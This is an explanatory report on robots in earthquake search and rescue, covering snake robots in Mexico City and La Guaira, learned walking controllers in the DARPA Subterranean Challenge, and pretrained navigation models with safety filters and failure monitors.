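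*Snake Robot Urban Search After the 2017 Mexico City Earthquake* (Whitman, Zevallos and colleagues, 2018) describes one outing on which the robot looked into two voids that ordinary search cameras could not reach. The team also confirmed that an open area in the building was unoccupied. Rescuers chose places to use the robot after watching it move for a couple of minutes, but they found no survivors with it.

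### Three days in La Guaira

The 2026 mission began when Beatriz Gonzalez, a Venezuelan living in Atlanta, asked the chatbot Grok who could help after the earthquakes of 24 June. Grok led her to a 2017 article about the Mexico City mission, and she found Choset's email address (Stepler, 2026, *‘Snakebots’ assist Venezuelan earthquake victims*).

Within 24 hours of her message, the team and its robots were in Miami waiting for a flight. They searched in La Guaira, one of the worst-hit cities, from 30 June to 3 July, starting six days after the earthquakes. According to Commercial UAV News, the chance of finding survivors is best in the first 72 hours. The robots were ready quickly, but there was no standing arrangement for calling them in, and the team had to find its own way into a country whose main airport had closed for a time.

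Carnegie Mellon University lists equipment failures, changing conditions, and problems with power, communications, transport and language. Darwin Mick drove the robot and repaired it during searches. Nico Zevallos-Roberts, who shared the driving and programming, speaks Spanish and handled much of the contact with responders and families. With so few people in the field, losing either of them might have hurt the mission more than losing one of the three robots.

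The university doesn't say what broke or how often, so nobody can compare these robots with the failure rates from the World Trade Center era. Most of the other difficulties were foreseeable. Venezuela already had daily power cuts before the earthquakes (Ramirez Uribe, 2026, *In Venezuela, a 'completely ineffective' government worsens earthquake disaster, experts say*). Goering (2026), in *Saving lives during Venezuela’s twin earthquake catastrophe*, attributes much of the destruction to buildings with a weak lower storey, whose floors tend to drop flat on top of one another. The laboratory had also already worked among slabs like that in Mexico City.

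The team could not know in advance the shape of any particular void or when an aftershock would change it. The published accounts do not link any of the robots' failures to either of these unknowns, so they give no evidence that an unforeseeable hazard stopped a search.

### What a few metres of video can rule out

At one building in La Guaira, a rescue team with dogs had detected no survivors, but infrared cameras had indicated that someone might be there. Chaco Prensa, a regional news site in Argentina, reports that the robot went 4.5 to 6 metres into an opening and that this ruled out anyone being there, alive or dead. The site names no source for the episode, so the details may be unreliable.

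The dogs and the infrared cameras could disagree even when both were working properly. An infrared camera measures the temperature of surfaces in view and cannot detect what is behind concrete. A warm patch may come from a person, a sun-warmed slab or something smouldering underneath. Dogs follow scent, which a draught through the rubble can carry away from where they are searching.

If the picture was clear, the robot's video could establish that nobody was lying in plain view along those few metres, and if the warm patch was in the same space, the crew could look directly at it. The video could not rule out a person behind a slab, under loose debris, in a side pocket, or further in than the robot went. "Alive or dead" is also a strong claim to make from video, since people watching the World Trade Center tapes repeatedly missed remains that were on the screen. The safest report to a commander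 would have been that the crew had seen no one in the part of the opening the robot had filmed.

A search camera on a pole can reach about as far as the robot did, but the robot could bend around corners and over drops that would stop a pole. This ability had also made it useful in Mexico City.

Other sensors might have given the crew more information. Travers noticed in 2017 that rescuers relied on dogs and microphones because smell and sound pass through concrete much better than light does. He wanted future snake robots to carry gas-leak detectors, microphones and speakers, but the accounts of the 2026 mission mention only a camera. Robohub describes a miniature rescue robot, the SMURF, that already has video and thermal cameras, microphones, speakers, and a chemical sensor that detects substances people give off, such as carbon dioxide and ammonia. A robot like that could have checked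 the disputed opening for heat, sound and breath on the same trip.

A lack of money may explain some of the slow progress. Murphy complained in 2021 that the field was at "about the same level" as it had been at the World Trade Center, and that ground robots for collapsed buildings had almost no funding because such collapses are rare and fire departments cannot afford the machines.

### Would more autonomy have helped?

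Quince offers the best case for autonomy. A robot that noticed the broken cable and drove itself back down the stairs would have saved the machine and perhaps four months of waiting. It would have had to track its position without satellite navigation, distinguish a lost link from a brief interruption, and get down steep stairs and around tight landings with a broken cable trailing near its tracks. A mistake could have left it upside down on a staircase that workers needed. In 2011 a backup radio was a much easier fix, and the engineers built one. A robot bought today might reasonably have both a backup radio and the ability to return by itself.

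More autonomy would have made little difference in Mexico City and La Guaira. It would not have helped the team get onto a site sooner, find an aeroplane, or charge a battery during a power cut. Joint coordination was already automatic, and this was useful because it let the driver think about where to go.

In La Guaira, it would also have helped to have software that kept a 3D record of which surfaces the camera had seen. The crew could then have told an empty corner from one that nobody had looked into, which would have made the negative finding more useful, and a person could still have done all the steering.

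### Learned systems elsewhere in the Venezuelan response

Learned components were used in Venezuela, but mostly far from the rubble. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) had its rapid assessment system, RAPIDA, running within hours of the earthquakes. RAPIDA combines AI-driven damage detection from satellite images with earthquake models, building databases and engineering assumptions. UNDP's first national estimate, published on 26 June, put 1.7 million structures in the affected area and direct damage at US$6.7 billion, according to its *The power of data* (2026).

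On 29 June RAPIDA estimated the rubble at 1.2 million tonnes. By mid-July, sharper images and checks on the ground had raised the figure to 2.1 million tonnes. UNDP had warned in every report that field inspections would have to validate the estimates. The error could have come from the learned damage detector or from a wrong engineering assumption about the weight of a collapsed building, and UNDP gives no separate error rate for the detector.

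Planners deciding how many trucks and dumping sites they will need can tolerate an error of that size because they can correct it weeks later. The error would be far more serious if a commander used the same map in the first days to decide which streets to search. UNDP says its early analysis gave the government and its partners a shared picture of the emergency, but does not describe anyone using it to choose search sites.

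From early July, UNDP and the government also flew drones over the priority areas to build 3D models of damaged neighbourhoods, and used AI to measure the volume of debris. In August, they were still planning to use AI to sort the debris by material. SIGIS, a Venezuelan mapping company, used drones and software to model three bridges from the 1950s, and engineers used the models to judge whether the bridges were sound.

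It is harder to tell which functions relied on machine learning in the drones that went closest to the victims. The Mexican brigade Topos Azteca used two models from the Israeli company XTEND, the Honey Badger and the XTENDER, which work in tandem. In a statement in JNS's *Israeli Company Xtend Unveils Second Generation of Its VR-Controlled Drone* (2022), the company says the XTENDER has "AI capabilities" and can navigate indoors without GPS while an operator guides it through a headset. That fits supervised autonomy, but "AI capabilities" could mean a learned person detector, learned navigation or something else, and a rescuer can't tell from the phrase how the drone behaves in dust.

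The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli drone tech helping Mexican rescuers in Venezuela* credits XTEND's drones with helping to save a man who had been trapped for more than 72 hours, but Commercial UAV News found no public report that drones had directly located survivors. Both can be right, since a drone may help by showing a crew a safe route to someone they already know about. Without the flight record, nobody outside the team can tell whether a machine-learning component found the man, a pilot saw him on the screen, or the crew had heard him before the drone took off.

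## The DARPA Subterranean Challenge: learned walking and autonomous teams on unseen courses

CERBERUS, a team of universities and companies, won the Subterranean Challenge, a contest for search robots that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2018 to 2021. The team's two papers on the contest describe its robots' software and where the robots got stuck. This is much more detail than rescuers in Venezuela had from a drone manufacturer's description, which did not let them tell which of the drone's functions were learned. In the final, four of the team's legged robots walked 1.7 kilometres under a learned controller without falling. They stood still for about half of their time on the course, for reasons that the team reports had little to do with walking.

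### Forty objects and one supervisor

DARPA wanted robots that could explore a mine, an underground building or a cave before a small team of people went in. It held the first event, the Tunnel Circuit, in a research mine in Pittsburgh in August 2019. The Urban Circuit followed in February 2020 in an unfinished nuclear power plant in Washington State. DARPA cancelled the Cave Circuit planned for that August. The final, held in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, in September 2021, combined all three kinds of terrain in one course.

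Teams had no map of the course. In the final they had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, including mannequins that stood in for survivors, backpacks, mobile phones and rooms filled with gas. A report scored a point if it named the right type of object and placed it within 5 metres of its true position. Each team could submit only 45 reports, which discouraged guessing. Only one human supervisor could communicate with the robots after they had entered, and the walls often cut the radio link. The supervisor could not drive a whole fleet in these conditions, so the robots had to do most of the exploring by themselves.

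DARPA also changed the course between runs without telling the teams. For the scored run of the final, it added a mechanism that closed an opening after a robot stepped in and an object that dropped from the ceiling when a robot passed nearby. Smoke machines started when something moved near them.

The teams did not know the layout, but DARPA told them in advance which types of object to look for, the temperature of the mannequins and the concentration of the gas. Finding a mannequin of known temperature is easier than finding a dust-covered person whose skin may be as cold as the concrete. Mistakes also mattered less than in a rescue. A team that overlooked a mannequin lost one point, the same as for a drill, and there was no extra penalty for leaving an occupied room because it looked empty.

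### Sixth in the mine, fifth in the power plant

CERBERUS relied mainly on ANYmal, a four-legged robot made by ANYbotics. The team also brought drones and a wheeled rover to carry a radio antenna into the course at the end of an optical fibre. Tranzatto, Mascarich and colleagues (2022) report in *CERBERUS* that the legged robots did badly at the first event. Each robot built an elevation map, a grid of ground heights, which its walking controller used to decide how to move. Puddles gave the depth cameras false readings, and slipping feet also corrupted the map. The controller then made the wrong movements, and the robots could not continue.

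The two ANYmals walked in all four runs and scored one point between them. The night before the last run, the team installed mapping and object-detection software on the rover. The supervisor teleoperated it with a joystick, watching its camera feeds, until the fibre wrapped around the wheels after 285 metres. That drive earned four of the team's five points, and CERBERUS finished sixth out of eleven teams.

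For the Urban Circuit, the team changed the depth sensor and installed a new walking controller, a neural network that controlled walking without relying on the terrain map. The robots now walked reliably enough to speed up from 0.2 or 0.3 metres a second (the team's two papers differ) to 0.45. They scored most of the team's seven points, and CERBERUS came fifth out of ten.

The trouble now came from the state machine, the programmed rules that determine whether a robot should explore, wait or return to the start. On one run, a bug kept sending an ANYmal named Bear back to the start even though it had been ordered to continue exploring. From about minute 38, the supervisor had to steer it more and more. At minute 54 he switched off autonomous exploration and guided the robot from point to point until the hour was up. Bear found three objects in total.

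Returning home is a fallback behaviour meant to save a robot that has lost contact or is running out of battery. A needless return keeps the robot safe but takes time from the search. In this run, the supervisor spent 16 minutes correcting Bear before he gave up on its autonomy, and he could intervene only because the radio worked. The second ANYmal, Badger, had the reverse problem on another course, where a bug stopped it from returning after it lost the radio link and from looking for a new area when it reached a dead end. During Bear's run, Badger also got stuck on an obstacle out of radio range, and the supervisor could not help it.

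### How a robot learns to walk in a simulator

For the final, CERBERUS adopted a controller that again used the elevation map for walking but could tolerate a bad map. Takahiro Miki, who was also a member of the CERBERUS team, and his colleagues describe its training in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022).

They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself to earn more. The program that turns sensor readings into actions is known as a policy. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

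J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count for more. A walking robot earns reward for moving in the direction and at the speed someone has commanded, and loses some for things like slipping or straining its motors. Early in training it falls constantly, which would wreck a real machine, so Miki's team did all of the training in simulation.

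Training in simulation creates a sim-to-real gap, the difference between the simulation and the physical world. A policy can earn high rewards by using features that exist only in the simulator. When Miki's team modelled stairs as a grid of heights, the faces of the steps were slightly sloped. The policy learned to rely on the slope and did worse on real stairs, so the team built the simulated stairs from boxes instead.

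The usual defence is to train in many different simulated worlds, in the hope that the real world will look like another variation of them. The team generated random terrain, including rough ground, steps and stairs, and made it harder as the policy improved. They also changed the robot's mass and the friction under its feet, and pushed its body with random forces. Training maximises the average of J over p(ξ), where ξ is one such set of conditions and p(ξ) is how often the simulator produces it.

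This average barely reflects performance in rare conditions. Suppose that one simulated world in a thousand contains a type of loose ground on which the policy always falls. Learning to walk on it would raise the average reward by only about a tenth of a per cent, so the fault has little effect on training. Conditions the simulator never produces, which include unforeseen hazards, have no effect at all.

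Miki's team trained two policies, first a teacher and then a student. The teacher received the exact height of the ground around each foot, the friction, and the forces acting on the body. A real robot has no access to this information, but it makes learning to walk much easier. The student learned to copy the teacher's actions using only what a real robot can sense, which is the position and motion of its joints and body, and a noisy elevation map.

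Noise in the map was central to the method. In most training runs, the student received a fairly good map. In some, the heights around a foot were wrong by a large offset, as they are when a robot's estimate of its position is off or when the ground gives way. In a few, noise made the map useless. To do well in all three cases, the student had to use what it sensed through its legs to determine whether the map was right.

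Two features of the student network make this possible. The first is a memory, so that what one foot has just touched can inform the next step. The second is a learned gate on the map. In simplified form, the network's internal estimate of its surroundings is

b = h + α·e

where h comes from the joint sensors and memory, e comes from the map, and α is a set of values between 0 and 1 that the network calculates afresh at every step. When α is close to 0, the robot is in effect walking blind. A review, *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022), calls this a "learn everything" approach, because even the amount of trust placed in the sensors is a learned quantity.

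Training pushed down two errors at once:

L = |a_S − a_T|² + w·|ŝ − s|²

The first term compares the student's action, a_S, with the teacher's action, a_T, in the same situation. The second compares the true terrain and physics, s, with the student's reconstruction of them, ŝ, and is weighted by w. Engineers can also use the reconstruction to see what the network has inferred about the ground, which helped them interpret the physical tests.

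In one of these tests, the robot walked up to a block of soft foam that its sensors registered as solid. Its foot sank, and the reconstructed height of the block dropped to match and stayed down after the foot lifted off. The sensors missed a transparent block, so the robot walked as if on flat floor until a foot hit the block, then began to step higher. It kept walking when the team covered its sensors. On a slippery platform, its estimate of friction fell once its feet began to slide. *Paper published in Science Robotics*, a post by co-author Vladlen Koltun, also describes an hour-long mountain hike in Switzerland, which the robot finished without a fall in the time the hiking guide recommends for people.

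### What CERBERUS ran in the final

*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) confirms that Miki's controller controlled walking in the final. This one controller handled the whole course, and nobody had to specify whether the terrain was stairs or rock. It was one of several learned components in a mostly programmed system.

| Function | Who or what performed it |
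|---|---|
| Assigning areas to robots, deciding which finds to report | Human supervisor |
| Driving the wheeled rover | Human supervisor, by teleoperation |
| Walking | Learned controller |
| Choosing where to explore next | Programmed search over a graph of possible paths |
| Choosing a safe path over nearby ground | Programmed planner that used learned scores for footholds and risk |
| Working out the robot's position and building maps | Programmed |
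| Spotting mannequins and most other objects in colour images | Learned detector |
| Finding gas and phones | Programmed thresholds on gas and Bluetooth readings |
| Reacting to faults and lost radio contact | Programmed rules |

The team had run 86 days of full field tests at 15 sites in four countries between 2018 and 2021. In the last year it went underground at least once a month, changing locations to avoid tuning the robots to a single site. The afternoon before the scored run, the team discussed late fixes to the planning and mapping software but left them out because it had not tested them enough.

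CERBERUS scored 23 points and missed 17 of the 40 objects, although it knew every type of object in advance. It used all 45 of its reports, and 22 of them scored nothing, even though the supervisor had checked what the robots sent him.

None of the four legged robots fell while walking 240, 687, 311 and 500 metres, a total of 1,738 metres. This is good evidence that the controller was sound on that course, but it can't establish that falls are very rare. The constant-rate formula for breakdowns also applies to falls, with distance in place of time. If a robot fell once every 580 metres on average, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of covering 1,738 metres without falling. We therefore can't confidently rule out a rate close to that, which would mean a 16 per cent chance of a fall on a 100-metre trip. The chance could be higher on rubble that is harder to cross than the Kentucky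 course.

The distances also do not show how long the robots stood still. By the team's figures, they were operating for between 31 and 69 per cent of their time on the course, with a time-weighted average of about 49 per cent.

The robot with the lowest figure, ANYmal 1, was heading for a new area when a moving obstacle blocked its path. It tried to continue for a while. Then a watchdog program, which checks whether a robot has stopped making progress, sent it a command to retrace its steps, but the obstacle blocked that route too. Only the supervisor could cancel the command. The robot was out of radio range, so he did not know it was still working, and it stayed there for the rest of the run.

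ANYmal 4 ran into a similar obstacle within radio range. The supervisor cancelled the order and restarted exploration, and the robot went elsewhere. The programmed fallback was based on the assumption that a path open on the way in would be open on the way out. That is a poor assumption in a building still settling after an earthquake. The supervisor's remedy was simple enough to automate. A robot could be programmed to look for another route if retracing its path makes no progress for a few minutes.

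The team lost more time because it set the threshold for reporting gas too low. The official gas concentration was 3,000 parts per million, but the team set the robots to report anything above 1,500, hoping to detect leaks from further away. As ANYmal 4 moved towards the source, it sent a new report each time it revised its estimate of the gas's position, for a total of 30 reports in five minutes. The supervisor had to deal with them while directing the other robots, and he scored nothing between minutes 15 and 33. In a rescue, a backlog like this might delay the response to a report of a survivor.

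With 18 minutes left, the team launched a drone to search the upper part of a large cave. The drone began exploring the space above the team's staging area instead, because the software offered no way to mark that space as off limits. A safety pilot landed it by hand. Neither this failure nor the flood of gas reports involved a learned component. Both came from settings that could have been tested, although the team had tested more than most.

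### The runner-up had the same score

A team from CSIRO Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, also scored 23 points. DARPA broke the tie in favour of CERBERUS because it had made its last successful report earlier, with more than a minute left. CSIRO Data61 made its last report with under 30 seconds to go.

According to Tranzatto and colleagues, who were on a rival team, CSIRO Data61 used tracked robots, drones and Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. The team paid special attention to drops in the ground, which are harder to sense than obstacles that stick up, and used reinforcement learning to get tracked robots through narrow gaps. As on the CERBERUS team, a person reviewed the robots' finds before submitting them. Tranzatto and colleagues do not explain how the Spots' walking controller worked, so the tie with CERBERUS cannot be used to compare learned walking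 with programmed walking.

CERBERUS's way of walking was apparently not the only route to a high score. The six highest-scoring teams all had four-legged robots, but their scores ranged from 23 down to 7. Two years earlier, only two of eleven teams had chosen legged robots as their main ground vehicles, and neither did very well. The machines had improved a great deal in the meantime, which makes CERBERUS's own improvement harder to explain. Between the Urban Circuit and the final, the team changed the walking controller, moved to a stronger, waterproof version of ANYmal, added a new path planner, and rebuilt its radio network and the supervisor's screens. Nobody ran the final with the old controller on the new robot, so the share of the improvement that came from learning is unknown.

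### Four ways for learned walking to fail

The most obvious danger in rubble is ground that looks solid but gives way. In the foam test, the controller recovered from a mild version of this. But foam stops sinking once the foot has compressed it, while a sheet of plasterboard over a hole does not. The ANYmals in the final weighed 55 kilograms. In a trot, two feet carry the body at a time, so each supports about 27 kilograms, not counting the impact of landing. If the surface breaks, an unsupported body falls 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second and 20 centimetres in two tenths. A controller that detects the error at first touch may save the robot over a shallow hole but will be too late over a deep one. This is an inference from the robot's weight and mechanics, since the results from the final include no such fall.

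Miki and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness at the edge of a narrow cliff or among stepping stones, where the sensors cannot detect the ground beyond and the map has a blank patch. The controller treats the surface as continuous there, so the robot may step off. It does not feel ahead with one foot, as a person in doubt would, probably because the teacher used in training always had the ground's position and never needed to test it, so the student had no such behaviour to copy.

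Misleading depth readings are well documented. Puddles were part of the reason the robots stopped in the Tunnel Circuit, before the team introduced the learned controllers. In the final, an error in one robot's estimate of its own position made its elevation map drift upwards until the ground appeared to be at knee height. The path planner then treated the robot's position as impossible and stopped producing paths. A programmed rule reset the map, which solved the problem. The robots also walked through smoke, and their positioning software kept working.

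The learned controller could fail where water hides a drop, though this is an inference. A flooded pit may register as a flat, consistent surface, which looks more reliable than the noisy maps that the student learned to ignore. The robot would detect the error through its legs only after it had begun to put weight on the water.

Smoke and dust may impair the search more than the walking. CERBERUS trained its object detector on about 40,000 labelled images from mines, caves and basements, but first removed those with the most smoke or blur. A mannequin in thick smoke was therefore unlike the images the detector had trained on, whereas the walking controller's training had included conditions with no usable map.

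Objects that shift under load are the least tested of these dangers. Varying the friction in simulation prepares a robot for a foot that slides, but a loose slab moves as a whole and takes the other feet with it. Imagine a slab of mass M that sticks out over an edge, with its centre of mass a distance d behind the edge. A robot of mass m tips it by standing further out than

x = M·d/m

A 100-kilogram slab whose centre of mass is 20 centimetres behind the edge of its support will tip once a 55-kilogram robot stands about 36 centimetres beyond that edge. No camera can measure how far back the centre of mass is if the rest of the slab is buried. This mechanism is also inferred. The moving obstacles in the final blocked routes but did not test it.

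The training reward also doesn't account for the danger a shifting slab poses to people beneath it. The controller is rewarded for staying upright and moving as commanded, so stepping off a tipping slab in time counts as perfect performance even if the slab lands on someone. Better balance could make this hazard worse by letting a robot cross debris that an older machine would have avoided or fallen on at the first step. Whatever chooses the route, or a separate run-time monitor, has to prevent this, and neither can rely on the walking controller to signal that anything went wrong.

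Damage to the robot itself has been a problem. In a practice run two days before the scored final, an ANYmal caught a foot in a railway track. As it tried to keep going, its motors drew too much current and the robot shut down. Miki and colleagues report that their controller cannot get a leg out of a narrow hole, because this requires movements very unlike normal walking. Rubble full of reinforcing bars has many such traps. A bent leg or a dead motor would raise a similar difficulty. The team varied the robot's mass, the friction and the outside forces in training, but a joint that no longer pushes is a different kind of change, and how the controller would walk with one can only be inferred.

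### Faster robots in 2026

The final took place five years ago, and legged robots have since become much more agile. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) presents APT-RL, a method that first trains a robot in a set of reusable skills and then uses reinforcement learning to combine them. Using only its onboard sensors and computer, the robot can cross stairs, hurdles, stepping stones, gaps and fallen branches with a single policy that switches between skills automatically. It briefly reaches speeds of up to 6 metres a second when dropping from a height.

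CERBERUS's robots walked at 0.7 metres a second in the final, although they could exceed 1. The comparison slightly overstates the newer robot's advantage, because gravity contributes to its speed in a drop. Anything that falls 1.8 metres reaches 6 metres a second from gravity alone.

The ability to cross stepping stones is a more important advance for rescue work than the speed. Stepping stones were one of the places where Miki and colleagues expected their controller to step into empty space. A robot that can cross them and jump gaps could reach voids that the ANYmals of 2021 could not. Fallen branches are the closest thing on the list to debris that may roll underfoot. A slab that tips, a crust over a hole and a trapped foot are harder tests, and success on the listed obstacles is only weak evidence that a robot could handle them.

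Higher speed also makes a robot more dangerous near people. Collision energy grows with the square of speed, so a 55-kilogram robot moving at 6 metres a second carries about 990 joules, compared with 13 at the pace CERBERUS chose for the final. Anyone who sends such a robot where a survivor may be lying will need to limit its speed and check that it can still cross gaps without a running start.

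## A pretrained navigation model on unfamiliar terrain: the Mars Yard experiment

In the Subterranean Challenge final, CERBERUS's robots used a learned controller to walk but a programmed search to decide where to explore. Newer navigation models, such as NoMaD, also learn to choose the path. NoMaD is a neural network that turns camera images into short routes for a robot to follow. In 2025 a research team tested it on a four-legged Spot robot in the Mars Yard, an outdoor imitation of the Martian surface at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). With the original version of NoMaD, the robot collided in every test case.

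### From camera images to candidate paths

Sridhar, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *NoMaD*, trained one network both to explore unknown places and to drive to a spot shown in a photograph, using more than 100 hours of recorded drives by several kinds of ground robot. The network learned by imitation, which means that training adjusted it to reproduce the path a robot took next, given the camera images from the drive. Such a model is called pretrained because others can use it on a new robot without training it again.

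The network first condenses the current and most recent camera images, along with a picture of the goal if there is one, into a list of numbers, c. The team hid the goal picture in half of the training examples so that the network would also learn to propose sensible moves without one.

Next comes a process called diffusion. The software starts with a random scribble of waypoints and cleans it up in ten steps:

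aₖ₋₁ = α · (aₖ − γ · ε(c, aₖ, k) + z)

Here aₖ is the path with k steps of cleaning left, ε is the network's estimate of the noise still in it, z is a small amount of new random noise, and α and γ set the size of each step. Starting from a different scribble gives a different path, so the robot gets several candidates. A programmed planner then picks one, for example one that leads towards unexplored space.

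Diffusion is useful because there is often more than one good path. At a junction, some of the recorded drives go left and others go right. NoMaD can propose paths in both directions, whereas a network that averaged the drives would send the robot into the wall between the two corridors.

None of these steps measures the distance to any object. Training penalizes the network for departing from the recorded path and for misjudging how long the robot will take to reach the goal, but it has no separate penalty for collisions. The network avoids obstacles only to the extent that the recorded drives avoided them and the new scene resembles the recorded ones.

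The team ran its own tests in indoor and outdoor places that the network had never been trained on. NoMaD succeeded in 98 per cent of its exploration runs, with an average of 0.2 collisions per run, compared with 77 per cent and 1.7 collisions for the best earlier system.

### Four versions in the Mars Yard

The Mars Yard team compared four versions of NoMaD in simulation and on the physical robot. In all of them, NoMaD proposed the paths and Spot's own software moved the legs. The first version was the original model, and the second was fine-tuned, or trained further, by the team. The third passed NoMaD's output through a safety filter, a separate programmed check that blocks or changes commands judged unsafe. The fourth was the team's own method, risk-guided diffusion.

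Fine-tuning did not eliminate the collisions. One likely reason is that recordings of good driving contain few examples of a robot hitting something or recovering from a bad position. More recordings of the same kind would teach the network what the new ground looks like, but very little about what to do when the robot is about to hit a rock.

A filter acts once the path is finished, while risk guidance acts as the path is forming. In general, guided diffusion adds a small correction at each cleaning step:

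a ← a − λ · ∇R(a)

R(a) is the estimated risk of path a, ∇R is the direction in which that risk rises fastest, and λ sets how strongly the method pushes the path the other way. In the Mars Yard, the estimate came from a slower, physics-based part of the software. The team reports that its method cut failure rates by up to a factor of four and reached goals as often as purely learned models, with no extra training.

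"Up to" marks the best case, and the ratio alone doesn't show how often runs still failed. If the comparison model failed every time, a fourfold reduction would still mean failure in one run in four. The result is also early, as *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) lists the experiment as a workshop paper, and workshops usually review papers more lightly than the main conferences do.

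The simple filter did nearly as well as risk guidance, so most of the improvement seems to come from having any separate check on the path, and much less from building that check into the diffusion process. This is useful for a rescue service because engineers can test a filter without the network and keep it when they replace the network.

Guidance should have a larger advantage in tight spaces. If all candidate paths are unsafe, a filter that can only reject them has to stop the robot, while guidance may bend one into a safe path. Open ground usually offers a way around an obstacle, so a test yard would rarely show this difference.

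### The same weakness indoors

Martian terrain is an extreme test for a model trained on everyday drives, but NoMaD also has trouble with much more ordinary obstacles. In *CARE*, Kim, Sim and colleagues (2025) put ten plastic boxes in a space of 3.5 by 2.8 metres and measured how far robots drove before first hitting something. They ran 20 trials with each of three small wheeled robots and stopped any run that passed 30 metres.

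On the LoCoBot, one of the three robots, NoMaD averaged 2.0 metres before its first collision, or about ten seconds at the top speed allowed. It averaged 1.4 and 2.9 metres on the other two. The crowd of unfamiliar boxes probably explains the LoCoBot result. A change of hardware can't be the cause, because Sridhar and colleagues had also tested NoMaD on a LoCoBot, and Kim's team used the same type of camera.

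In *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) tested NoMaD and four similar models on a Spot and a tracked robot. On a straight 3.7-metre indoor run with the tracked robot, NoMaD failed to detect that it had arrived and failed to avoid a collision. Two older and simpler models, GNM and ViNT, succeeded in all three of their trials. On a 19-metre route across a snowy car park, NoMaD finished an average of 10.8 metres from the goal, compared with 1.1 metres for GNM. The samples are small, but they are evidence against the idea that a more elaborate network will handle obstacles better.

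Some newer models do better. *NavWAM* (2026) reports 24 physical runs for each of three models, using the same starting points. One model failed 20 times, another 10 times, and NavWAM itself 5 times. Two of NavWAM's five failures were collisions or safety stops by the operator.

### When the filter's own map is wrong

CARE, the add-on that Kim and colleagues were testing, shows how a filter works and where it can go wrong. A second learned network estimates distances from the same camera picture that NoMaD uses. Programmed rules turn those distances into a map of nearby obstacles seen from above. Each obstacle then pushes the planned path away with a strength of

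F = 1/d³

where d is the estimated distance between the obstacle and a point on the path. The software rotates the path in the direction of the strongest combined push, up to a fixed limit. If this calls for a sharp turn, the robot turns on the spot before it moves forward.

With CARE, the LoCoBot's average distance before a collision rose from 2.0 to 21.7 metres. For the other two robots, it rose only about threefold. Kim and colleagues link the differences to the cameras and the quality of the distance estimates.

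The formula makes the push very sensitive to errors in those estimates. If the network estimates an obstacle to be at twice its true distance, the push falls to an eighth of its proper strength. If the network misses the obstacle altogether and the map is empty, CARE leaves NoMaD's path unchanged.

The chance that an unsafe command reaches the motors is

P(unsafe path proposed) × P(filter passes it, given that it is unsafe)

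Suppose, with invented figures, that the navigation model proposes an unsafe path one time in five and the filter misses one unsafe path in fifty. The robot then carries out an unsafe command once in 250 decisions. If dust covers the camera, so that half of the proposed paths are unsafe and the filter misses half of those, the rate rises to one in four. The dust degrades both the model and the filter, so an engineer who had measured the filter only in clear air would not foresee this increase.

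A laser scanner would make the filter less dependent on the camera, though water, glass and thick dust can cause false laser readings too. Even a perfect map of surfaces wouldn't show whether they will bear weight, so a filter that computes risk from slope and step height could let the robot onto ground that gives way. Any proof that the filter keeps the robot out of high-risk areas applies only to areas the filter itself rates as high-risk.

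A filter can also make the opposite error and classify a hanging curtain or a cloud of dust as a wall. This is less dramatic, but it can still end a search if it blocks the only route. A more cautious filter is more likely to make this error. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier method, MonoNav, as so conservative around obstacles that it often fails to complete its task.

### From a test yard to rubble

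The Mars Yard experiment shows most clearly that a navigation model's success in many ordinary places is poor evidence that it will work in a very unusual one. Rubble differs from recorded office and street driving at least as much as a field of rocks does. A rescue team considering a pretrained navigation model should assume that it will collide until tests on similar debris show otherwise, and should want a separate check on its paths. In a collapsed building, as on Mars, nobody can reach a stuck robot.

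The physical conditions are less alike. A test yard is open to the sky, its rocks mostly stay where they are, and a robot can often drive around them. In a void, debris may hang from above, the floor may move, and there may be too little room for the robot to turn on the spot, as CARE requires.

A rover on Mars can usually stop while engineers study its pictures and decide what to do, but a rescue team often can't wait that long.

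A collision in the Mars Yard mainly threatens the robot, whereas in rubble even a light bump could shift debris onto someone. A fourfold reduction in failures in the yard therefore doesn't imply a fourfold reduction in risk to trapped people.

### Watching the model for signs of trouble

A filter checks commands against an estimate of the surroundings, while a run-time monitor tracks the learned component itself and raises an alarm when failure seems likely. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), monitoring works on large, complicated systems but gives weaker guarantees than a full mathematical check.

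Different monitors detect different signs of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents Sentinel, a monitor with two parts. One checks whether a robot's successive plans contradict each other. The other uses a model trained on images and text to assess whether the task is progressing, since a robot can follow a consistent plan without making progress.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a monitor that combines two other signals. It is designed for generative policies, which, like NoMaD, produce many possible actions from random starting points.

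The first signal is how unfamiliar the camera image is. FIPER uses a fixed network with random settings, g, which turns a summary of the image, o, into a list of numbers. The team trains a second network, f, to reproduce those numbers using images from successful runs. The score is the gap between them:

s = |f(o) − g(o)|

On familiar images the two networks agree closely. On an out-of-distribution input, f has had no practice, so the gap usually grows.

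The second signal is how scattered the proposed actions are. FIPER generates a batch of them and calculates their entropy, a measure of disorder. Entropy is high when the paths point in many directions, but low when they form two tight groups, one to the left of a pillar and one to the right, even if the groups are far apart.

FIPER adds up each score over the last few moments and raises an alarm only if both totals are too high. An unfamiliar image alone doesn't trigger an alarm, because a policy can often handle something new.

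### Where to set the alarm

Someone still has to decide how high is too high. Many recent monitors use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold from a number of successful calibration runs. For each run, the engineers record the highest score the monitor gave. With n runs and a false-alarm limit of α, they sort those scores and set the threshold at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

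where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 99 runs and a limit of 5 per cent, k is 100 × 0.95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

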